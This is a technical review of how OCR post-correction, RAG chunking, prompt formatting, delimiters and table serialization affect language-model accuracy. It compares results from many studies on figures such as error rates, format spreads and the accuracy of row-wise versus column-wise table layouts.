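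In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) transcribed 94 snippets from Swiss newspapers by hand, ran five OCR engines on the same snippets, and had ten language models correct the OCR output. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate by 44.5% on average, and Qwen3.7 Max reduced the word error rate by 61.0%. But when Gómez Rey and colleagues had Qwen3-8B correct the output of five converters, each converter's average accuracy fell. Marker's fell from 98.7% to 82.8%, and that of Docling with Tesseract fell from 89.1% to 78.8%.

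The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. The weakest corrector in the newspaper study, Qwen3 32B, raised the character error rate by 2.4% on average because it added text instead of only repairing it. Gómez Rey and colleagues used an even smaller model from the same family, and it sometimes returned explanations when they had asked only for the corrected text. The choice of measure matters too, since Qwen3 32B also reduced the word error rate by 35.7% and would have seemed successful to a researcher who measured only word errors.

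The source material also differed. The Spanish works contain Latin terms and early medieval names, and the model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The language of a document can also matter. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) reports that Kanerva and colleagues found strong gains for English documents but poor results for Finnish, which was rare in some models' training data.

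Correction also tends to help less when a text starts with few errors, because there is little to fix and a lot of correct text that could be damaged. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026), four teams corrected English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century. The best system lowered the error rate from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest set of German books, and from 5.46% to 0.82% on the noisiest set.

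One team used Qwen3-8B, the model from the Spanish study, without further training. It lowered the error rate on English texts from 2.15% to 1.76% but raised it on French texts from 1.76% to 1.85%. Even in French it improved many more passages than it made worse, so a minority of severe failures must have outweighed the gains. The competition's scoring ignored capital letters and punctuation, so it was more lenient than the count used by Gómez Rey and colleagues, which treats every modernised comma as an error.

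Researchers have tried to prevent harmful corrections by checking each edit. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, trained a small model to undo doubtful changes and tested it on the competition's texts. It improved the results of all five language models that Fonseca Cacho ran, but it raised the winning team's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65% because it also undid good corrections. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) found that a corrector trained on one OCR engine's mistakes had no effect on the output of systems that made different mistakes, or made it worse.

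Lower error rates do not always lead to better answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested a system that searches the newspapers on 384 questions. Correcting the text raised answer correctness from 63.6% to 65.9% when a second model re-ranked the search results. Without re-ranking, correction made little difference to answer correctness and worsened the ranking of the search results, from 74.4% to 69.7% on a standard measure. The researchers conclude that correction matters less for question answering than for preserving an archive.

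A model that corrects OCR text can lower the character error rate (CER) while hiding an error. In one receipt, OCR misread the date 7/6/2016 as 7/0z018, and the model changed it to 7/02/2018. The model's date is three edits from the true date and the OCR misreading is four, so the correction lowers the CER, but it replaces an obvious error with a plausible wrong date. Keeping the original OCR text next to the corrected version would let a later check find dates, amounts and names that the model changed.

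### What chunking cuts off

A RAG system then splits the converted text into chunks. A split can separate table rows from their column headers, or figures from a note that they are in thousands of euros. It can also separate a pronoun from the word it refers to. A chunk that begins "It may be cancelled with 30 days' notice" doesn't identify the contract, so a search for the contract's name may miss the chunk, and a model that receives it may apply it to the wrong contract. Splitting doesn't affect the CER because the characters are all correct.

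*Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) compared splitting at a fixed length with recursive chunking, which splits at natural breaks such as paragraphs where it can. For questions about the main text, the median F1 score of the retrieved text was about 0.5 with recursive chunking and 0.3 with fixed-length chunks. For questions about the opening pages, it was 0 with every method. Leftover characters from conversion, such as the rows of dots in a table of contents, remained after cleaning and interfered with the search.

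However, restoring lost context does not always help. *CHOP* (2026) tested a method that adds a contextual prefix to each chunk. When the system retrieved ten chunks, its answers had an F1 score of 0.408, compared with 0.407 for plain 500-token chunks. Another common remedy is to overlap neighbouring chunks, so that a sentence near a split appears in both. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap had no measurable benefit and made the index more expensive. The study used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries whose answers often lie in a single passage, so the result may not apply to contracts or financial tables, where a figure depends on a header or definition elsewhere.

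Better chunking cannot restore information lost in conversion. Sun and colleagues tested two chunking methods on InduOCRBench, one that followed the document's structure and one in which a language model chose the splits. The average gap between OCR text and checked text was 16.2 points with one method and 16.7 with the other.

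## How much do layout and punctuation change the answer?

Even when the text inserted into a template is complete and correct, someone has to choose its formatting. A field's name can end in a colon or a dash, a blank line or a hash sign can separate two examples, and the whole prompt can be plain text or JSON, a notation that uses braces and quoted names. People ignore most of these choices when they read, but studies since 2023 have reported effects on language models ranging from under one percentage point to over 80.

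### Searching for the best and worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that estimates a model's spread on a task. The program uses a small grammar to define which formats count as equivalent. In this grammar, a prompt consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the data. The program can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization of the descriptors, and the style of numbered lists (A, 1 or I, with or without brackets), but not the wording of the descriptors. "Passage: … Answer: …" is therefore equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to "Text: … Reply: …". The instructions, the examples and their order stay the same, except that the program updates the instructions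 to match any change in the option labels.

Testing every format on every question is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a model would have to give 320,000 answers for one task. FormatSpread handles this like a gambler facing many slot machines with unknown payouts:

1. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. In each round, it draws one plausible accuracy for every format from these estimates and picks the format with the highest draw.
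3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the estimate.
4. After using half of its budget to look for the best format, it uses the other half to look for the worst.

The search tests promising formats on more questions and soon drops poor ones. With a limit of 51,200 answers, it came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points for a search that divided the questions equally among the formats.

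Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks that required choosing a label or an option, usually with one or five examples in the prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The often-quoted figure of 76 points is a maximum, which LLaMA-2-13B reached on one task. In a wider search of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6, although the researchers scored the two models differently.

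Some of the changes behind these numbers are tiny. In one task, the model had to decide whether a short passage expressed a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

The researchers also found no evidence that small changes lead steadily to a better format. For each of 24 tasks, they took 300 chains of two small changes and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in about a third of the chains, as would be expected by chance. A designer who adjusts a template one character at a time may therefore get little guidance from the result of the previous change.

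Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points in another format 14.1% of the time. All the models in this experiment are now old, and most had not been further trained to follow instructions.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Designers more often choose between whole formats than between single characters. Markdown marks headings with hash signs and emphasis with asterisks, and YAML puts each name and value on its own indented line. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. Each prompt had the same five parts: a role for the model, the task instructions, examples, instructions about the output, and the request. The table gives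 the best and worst formats for two 2023 models, out of the four OpenAI models tested.

| Test | GPT-3.5: best and worst | GPT-4-turbo: best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| HumanEval (writing short Python functions) | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| Finding names in financial text | Plain text 37.2, YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.8, plain text 49.3 |
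| Translating Java code into C# | JSON 78.4, plain text 66.5 | Markdown 77.0, plain text 68.2 |

On MMLU, GPT-3.5's best format was GPT-4-turbo's worst, and vice versa. The same reversal happened when the models had to identify names in financial text. He et al. also found that two versions of GPT-3.5 shared most of their top formats, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared few. A template tuned for one model may therefore be a poor choice after an upgrade.

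The largest gap in the study belonged to a third model, an earlier version of GPT-4, which scored 76.2% on HumanEval with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. On the same test, GPT-4-turbo had a gap of 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. (The researchers picked the best and worst formats after seeing the scores and then tested the difference between them, a method that makes differences look more significant than they are.)

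A later experiment on the same coding problems found almost no format effect. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, gave GPT-4o the 164 HumanEval problems in several versions and ran each problem ten times per version. The original problems have inconsistent headings and include the misspelling "for examble". The researchers moved the text into JSON, Markdown and YAML without correcting the wording. GPT-4o's code passed the tests 90.1% of the time with JSON, 89.0% with Markdown, 88.6% with the original layout and 87.3% with YAML. None of the differences between these four versions was significant. JSON, nominally the best format here, had been the worst for the 2023 version of GPT-4.

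Thureck and colleagues also had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the problem descriptions to make them clearer. The pass rate fell to 74.8% with the rewrites, and GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7% of the originals. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites, so some may have changed the task, which would make the drop an effect of content rather than format. Their statistical test also treated the versions as unrelated groups instead of comparing each problem with itself, so it could have missed a small format effect.

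### The character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller choice, the character that separates the examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 delimiters (29 punctuation marks and symbols, plus the line break) and changed nothing else. The table gives their results on MMLU and the spread on ARC, a set of science questions.

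| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Average on MMLU | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 45.6 | not given |

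Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models at the top of the MMLU ranking by choosing the delimiter. The hash sign, which many people use to mark sections, was Qwen's worst delimiter.

The spread depended heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-70B varied by only 2.6 points on ARC, but by about 40 on a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where the 8-billion-parameter version varied by 29. A single figure for a model's sensitivity to delimiters would therefore mean little.

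GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points comes mostly from its low score with one delimiter, the question mark. Its average over the other 29 delimiters is 70.6%, which is 8 points below its best score. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance in the 30 scores. This matters to anyone who uses a question mark as the delimiter, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's answers change with every change of punctuation.

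Su and colleagues raised average scores by adding a line to the prompt that named the character separating the examples. Qwen's average rose from 49.7% to 63.9% on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 52.2% to 77.8% on the everyday-knowledge questions. On ARC, the three models they tested gained 1.5 to 5 points. They reported averages, so it is unclear how much the gap between the best and worst delimiters narrowed. Training a small model on text with randomly varied delimiters did not help.

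Line breaks and exclamation marks did well across the three families of open models, and a line break is already the usual choice. Su and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple and did not try to get the best score from each model. The models also date from 2024, so users of a more careful prompt or a newer model should not expect spreads of the same size.

### Typos, stray spaces and extra text

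Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes on newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways:

- Word-level changes, which add typos, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
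- Added text, such as a role for the model to play, an emotional appeal, or a further explanation of the question.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

Only the spacing and padding changes are clearly just formatting. A typo replaces characters, deleting a word removes text, and a role adds text. Romanou and colleagues use a looser test, counting a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it.

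GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words) and found that only five had lost something essential, so 99.8% were preserved. Some failures came from splitting "greater than", which can break the logic of a question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 94.0% of cases. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the disagreements were presumably over questions that the experts thought had lost something essential. The true share of preserved questions may therefore be closer to 94% than to 99.8%.

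The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
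| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The drop of about 21% reported in the abstract is for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the main comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was padded with quotation marks on both sides. Padding with either spaces or line breaks lowered its accuracy by less than 4 points and slightly raised Claude Opus 4.5's.

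Every model, including the two commercial ones, lost more than 6 points when words were damaged, but the damage was heavy. Each word had a 50% chance of a typo by default. By comparison, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14% of health search queries contain any typo. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, 4.6 to deleted words and 6.5 to runs of extra spaces, but only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table.

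Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, and it scored 74.0% on the unaltered tests, below Qwen3-32B's 81.5%. The GPT-5 results therefore probably overstate the problem for someone who lets it reason for longer.

When the researchers damaged HumanEval prompts in the same way, word-level changes cut the open models' pass rates to nearly zero, from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models copied the damage into their programs and wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python cannot run, so a program could fail every test even if the reasoning behind it was sound. In a pipeline, the same thing can happen to an account number or a file name that a later program has to match exactly.

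A single change to the prompts also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Swapping two neighbours is enough to count as a change, and some models had close scores, such as Llama-3.3-70B at 66.4% and Llama-3.1-70B at 64.7%. Romanou and colleagues also measured how similar the rankings were before and after a change, on a scale where 1 means the same order and swapping one pair of neighbours gives about 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so they usually moved only a model or two. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, a substantial reshuffle. The analysis did not include Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

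They also asked how much of the variation in a model's results came from the questions and how much from the way the prompt presented them. Some questions are so hard for a model that it fails every version, while it gets others right in one version and wrong in the next. This flipping accounted for about half of the variation in whether answers were correct in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. These shares depend on which changes were tested, because harsher changes would produce more flips.

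Each share is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran every version of a question only once. If a model answers the same prompt differently from run to run, some answers would flip even without a change to the prompt, and they could not separate those flips from the ones the change caused.

Step-by-step reasoning protected Claude Opus 4.5 only weakly. With reasoning, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6% when the questions contained typos, deleted words or extra spaces. Without it, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%. The loss shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a difference of 0.41. Reasoning raised accuracy in both conditions by more than it reduced the loss. (These scores leave out questions for which the scoring program could not find an answer in the reply, so they are not comparable with the table.)

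When the researchers applied pairs of changes, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45%, far more than with any single change. The order of the two changes also affected the result. A real document may well combine a bad scan, a careless copy and a template with odd spacing.

### Prompts in medicine

It can be hard to tell what kind of change made models perform worse on a medical task. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested whether models could apply a guideline on which cancer drugs an insurer pays for. All six models performed worse when given the guideline as parsed Markdown text. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 10.8, and both losses were statistically significant. The other four lost less, and their losses could be due to chance.

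The software that parsed the guideline may have lost part of its structure, such as which conditions belonged to which drug. The models may therefore have done worse with Markdown because content was missing, because the format was different, or both, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that a tidy text version of a document must be easier for a model to use.

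*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. GPT-4o matched the reference recommendations in 91.7% of the original cases, and the physicians matched them in 90.5%. When the researchers rewrote the patients' accounts in a more colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewriting they tried. A patient's tone can carry medical information, so these drops may not come from format alone. Still, a model can outscore physicians on tidy cases and be less dependable with the way patients actually write.

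Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, calls the sensitivity of medical models unacceptable, based on much smaller effects. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 94.2% when sentences were restructured. The study tested older models on 100 questions for each kind of change, and its similarity scores can miss clinically important differences such as a dropped "no".

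### What the largest effects have in common

Most of the effects above 20 points come from multiple-choice or classification tests where the whole answer is one label, often with examples in the prompt. Most also come from models that are small, old or both. Adding examples can increase or reduce the effect. When Romanou and colleagues added them, the damage from padding rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points for Qwen3-8B but fell from 6.7 to 4.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. Padding can also harm long answers, and it cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on school maths problems from 65.1% to 20.5%.

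The numbers are also large because researchers report the spread between the best and worst formats, which can only grow as they try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks. A team that picks one sensible template is unlikely to land on the worst of 320, so the gap between the best format and a typical one is a better estimate of its expected loss. For Su and colleagues' Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, that gap was 6.6 points, while the spread was 16.1.

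The worst case still matters when a company cannot choose the format, for instance because its customers write the prompts. It also matters when someone compares two models, because a template that happens to suit one of them can determine which scores higher.

Large commercial models are also affected, by 45.6 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 for GPT-5. But in the two newest models that Romanou and colleagues tested, damaged words lowered scores far more than padding did, by 6.5 points against 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 against 0.8 for GPT-5. In a pipeline that runs models like these, repairing garbled text is likely to help more than searching for the ideal punctuation.

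## Does it matter how a table is written out as text?

A table row gives several facts about one thing, and a column gives the same kind of fact about several things. Text runs in only one direction, so writing a table out as text separates some values that were next to each other in the table. The choice of table format can change which values are next to each other and how far each value is from its column name, whereas the choices in the previous section, such as colons and line breaks, mostly leave the words in the same order.

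### One table in five layouts

Take three orders from the wholesaler's file. CSV (comma-separated values) puts the column names on the first line and one order on each line after it:

```
order,customer,amount
10482,Harlow Ltd,1250.00
10483,Novak Tools,380.50
10484,Brandt AG,2115.00
```

Markdown draws a grid with vertical bars, and a line of hyphens marks off the column names:

```
| order | customer | amount |
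|---|---|---|
| 10482 | Harlow Ltd | 1250.00 |
| 10483 | Novak Tools | 380.50 |
| 10484 | Brandt AG | 2115.00 |
```

JSON can store each row as a record that pairs every value with its column name:

```
[
{"order": 10482, "customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount": 1250.00},
{"order": 10483, "customer": "Novak Tools", "amount": 380.50},
{"order": 10484, "customer": "Brandt AG", "amount": 2115.00}
]
```

HTML puts tags around every cell, every row and the whole table:

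```
<table>
<tr><th>order</th><th>customer</th><th>amount</th></tr>
<tr><td>10482</td><td>Harlow Ltd</td><td>1250.00</td></tr>
<tr><td>10483</td><td>Novak Tools</td><td>380.50</td></tr>
<tr><td>10484</td><td>Brandt AG</td><td>2115.00</td></tr>
</table>
```

These four layouts go row by row, which programmers call row-major order. The same table can also go column by column (column-major order), with each column name in front of its values:

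```
order: 10482 | 10483 | 10484
customer: Harlow Ltd | Novak Tools | Brandt AG
amount: 1250.00 | 380.50 | 2115.00
```

| Layout | Characters, with spaces and line breaks | What stands beside 380.50 | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 95 | The customer's name | Commas |
| Column by column | 110 | The other amounts | Bars |
| Markdown | 141 | The customer's name | Bars and spaces |
| JSON records | 190 | The word "amount" | Every column name, in every row |
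| HTML | 248 | Tags, then the customer's name | Tags around every cell |

Longer layouts also use more tokens. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, wrote 1,089 tables in several formats and counted an average of 149 tokens per table for CSV, 217 for Markdown and 392 for HTML. HTML took 2.6 times as many tokens as CSV, the same ratio as the character counts above. They did not test JSON.

Suppose someone asks how much Novak Tools ordered. In CSV, Markdown or HTML, a reader finds the Novak row, sees that "amount" is the third column, and takes the third value. In the column-by-column layout, the reader sees that Novak is the second customer and takes the second amount. In JSON, the reader finds the Novak record and reads the value after "amount", without counting. Counting is easy with three orders, but a table with 60 columns or 500 rows can require a lot of it.

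The five layouts carry the same content only because this table is simple. In a financial report, one "Revenue" heading may cover two columns, "Q1" and "Q2". HTML can record this, but CSV and standard Markdown have no notation for merged cells, so the converter must leave the second heading cell empty or write "Revenue" twice. Converting such a table from HTML to Markdown may therefore lose information, and a drop in accuracy would then be partly due to that loss.

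### Early tests and the merged-cell problem

*Table Meets LLM* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven simple tasks, such as looking up a cell, retrieving a row, counting rows and columns, and finding merged cells. Microsoft's summary of that work, *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, reports that the models did 6.76% worse with CSV and similar formats than with HTML. Even the best input design averaged only 65.43% over the seven tasks.

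Other parts of the prompt mattered more than the table format. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025) reports that, in the same experiments, accuracy fell by up to 50% when the prompt had no worked example, and by up to 20% when the researchers changed the order of the input or left out the marks that separate its parts.

In *TableEval*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tables, collecting 617 from financial reports, research papers and government data published in 2024. They wrote 2,325 questions about the tables, in six categories, and compared HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science, on three models. They report F1 scores out of 100, based on another model's judgment of which parts of each answer were right.

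The overall average weights each category equally. One category covers only the table's structure, meaning its number of rows and columns and which cells are merged. Removing this category from the published averages changes the overall result.

| Model and questions | HTML | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all six categories | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, without structure questions | 82.7 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
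| Qwen2.5-14B, all six categories | 72.5 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without structure questions | 76.5 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all six categories | 53.2 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without structure questions | 57.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 |

HTML and LaTeX scored 2 to 3 points higher than Markdown with the two stronger models and 4 to 5 points higher with Llama. Without the structure questions, HTML's advantage disappears for Qwen and shrinks to 1.6 points for Llama, while GPT-4o does slightly better with Markdown. Much of GPT-4o's gain from Markdown comes from a category with only 31 conversations, so it could easily be due to chance.

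Scores on the structure questions differ widely between formats. On merged cells, GPT-4o scored 74.8 with HTML and 34.1 with Markdown. Markdown can't mark a merged cell, so the model had to guess from blanks and repeated words, and reading the input better would not have fully solved the problem. Counting rows and columns gives cleaner evidence of a format effect, because both formats contain the answer. Llama scored 41.6 on counting with HTML and 21.6 with Markdown, perhaps because HTML tags mark the start and end of each row.

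Researchers often choose a format for convenience, and the choice affects their scores. *TableEval* uses Markdown for its main ranking of 19 models, which lowers the structure scores. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) also uses Markdown by default, though two of its four test sets have headings nested in several levels.

### Six formats on five large models

Kim and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They compared CSV, Markdown, HTML and LaTeX with two extensions of Markdown: MultiMarkdown, which lets a heading span several columns, and their own LTEM, which marks merged cells explicitly. They used synthetic tables and 515 real ones from HiTab, a test set of tables with several levels of headings. For the synthetic tables, a program determined each table's shape, Claude models filled in the cells, and GPT-5-mini wrote questions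 with short answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after some standardising of the text.

| Format | Synthetic tables | HiTab | Tokens per synthetic table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 28.9% | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 29.5% | 392 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 28.1% | 215 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 28.5% | 217 |
| CSV | 80.8% | 26.6% | 149 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 29.2% | 227 |

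Five of the six formats score within half a point of each other on the synthetic tables. LaTeX trails by about 3.5 points, mostly because of one model, Qwen3-235B, which accounts for about 84% of the difference between LTEM and LaTeX in the paired counts of right and wrong answers. The other four models lost an average of 0.7 points with LaTeX. On HiTab, LaTeX ranked second and CSV ranked last, 2.9 points behind HTML.

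Merged cells mattered much less here than in *TableEval*. Even on the synthetic tables that contain them, LTEM beat Markdown by only 0.4 points. The questions explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to mention headers, merging, rows, columns or layout, so their questions concern the data, while those in *TableEval* were about the merging itself. A model can often work out which quarter a figure belongs to even if it can't tell which cells are merged.

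Two other choices made the study more likely to find only a small difference between formats. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that two small models had answered the same way as GPT-5-mini, which removed the questions most likely to confuse a model. They also used small tables. Plain tables with headers averaged about six rows and three columns, and the most complex kind averaged 16 rows and 12 columns.

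### The whole prompt or just the table?

*Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The paper introduces a language that separates a prompt's content from its presentation. The researchers generated 73,926 styles of one prompt for answering questions about Wikipedia tables, picked 100 at random, and tested each on 283 questions with eight inexpensive models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.0% with its worst style and 61.8% with its best. Llama 3 70B ranged from 15.2% to 65.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 71.7% to 83.0%.

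These ranges reflect more than the table format, because the styles also varied the syntax of the whole prompt, the captions above each part, and whether the worked examples appeared as earlier messages in a chat. When the researchers averaged over all the styles for each table format, the leading formats scored close together. DeepSeek V3 averaged 80.1% with HTML and 80.0% with JSON, and Llama 3 70B averaged 60.1% with either Markdown or HTML. At least eight table formats shared the 100 styles, so a typical average covers about a dozen styles or fewer.

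The researchers also repeatedly split the questions at random and checked whether the styles ranked in the same order on different parts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Phi-3 Medium scored 0.93, DeepSeek V3 0.35 and Gemini 0.31. The best style for either of these stronger models on one set of questions is therefore a weak predictor of the best style on another.

### Similar averages, different answers

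*The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested the table format separately from the rest of the prompt. It gave 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, about 100 examples from each of ten sets of table tasks. Each table appeared in seven formats, and in each format it was either unchanged or had one of four alterations, such as shuffled rows or swapped rows and columns, which made 35 versions of every question.

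No format was consistently best. The largest difference between formats in any one model's overall score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on individual questions varied much more. The gap between the highest and lowest of a question's 35 scores averaged 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.51 for Mixtral-8x7B, the least consistent model. Changing the format seems to change which questions a model gets right more than how many.

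These gaps overstate the number of answers that flip from right to wrong. On six of the ten task sets, the scorer measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, so a harmless rephrasing changes the score. The gaps also widen as researchers add versions, as any spread does.

The results still matter for choosing a model, because rankings based on a single format agreed poorly with each other. Using ten formats instead of one made the rankings much more consistent, and asking 50 questions in two formats gave about as stable a ranking as asking 100 questions in one. A company with few labelled examples can therefore compare models more reliably by testing each example in several formats.

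### Relational locality

Unlike these studies, *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) varied the table's shape and layout together under close control, and found very large effects in opposite directions.

Their main experiment used tables of 256 cells in five shapes, ranging from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. They made 300 tables of each shape and filled them with random strings and numbers, never repeating a value within a table. They wrote each table both row by row, with the column names listed once at the top as in CSV, and column by column, with each column name in front of its own values.

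The question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, as in the question about Novak's amount. Each model answered 3,000 prompts. The table shows which layout was more accurate and by how many points.

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Row by row, 42.3 | Row by row, 1.3 | Column by column, 39.3 |
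| Qwen2.5-3B | Row by row, 51.7 | Row by row, 6.0 | Column by column, 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Row by row, 54.0 | Column by column, 17.7 | Column by column, 59.0 |

For the two Qwen models, the differences on the tallest and widest tables are far too large to be due to chance, though the small differences on the square tables could be. The table, the question and the answer are the same in each pair, so the layout must have caused the large differences.

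Ma and colleagues found that most wrong answers were real values from the wrong cell. On the widest tables written row by row, Qwen2.5-Coder picked a value from the correct row 69.0% of the time but from the correct column only 4.0% of the time. On the tallest tables written column by column, it picked the correct column 77.0% of the time and the correct row 7.0%. A cell chosen at random would be in the correct row of the wide tables, or the correct column of the tall ones, 25% of the time. It would be in the correct column of the wide tables, or the correct row of the tall ones, 1.6% of the time.

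This kind of mistake would return Novak's discount code instead of Novak's amount in a wide order file written row by row, and another customer's amount in a long one written column by column.

Ma and colleagues call this pattern relational locality. A model recovers a relation more reliably when the text keeps the related items together. Row-by-row text keeps all the facts about Novak together, but the model has to use position to link each value to its column name. Column-by-column text with a name on each column keeps the values with their column name, but the model has to match positions across columns to find Novak's amount.

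A second experiment varied the number of rows and columns separately and measured how each changed the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. With row-by-row text, doubling the columns multiplied the odds by 0.41, while doubling the rows multiplied them by 0.80. A model that starts at 50% accuracy, where the odds are 1, would fall to 29% (0.41 / 1.41) if the columns doubled and to 44% (0.80 / 1.80) if the rows doubled. With labelled columns, doubling the rows lowered the odds more, multiplying them by 0.41, compared with 0.71 for doubling the columns.

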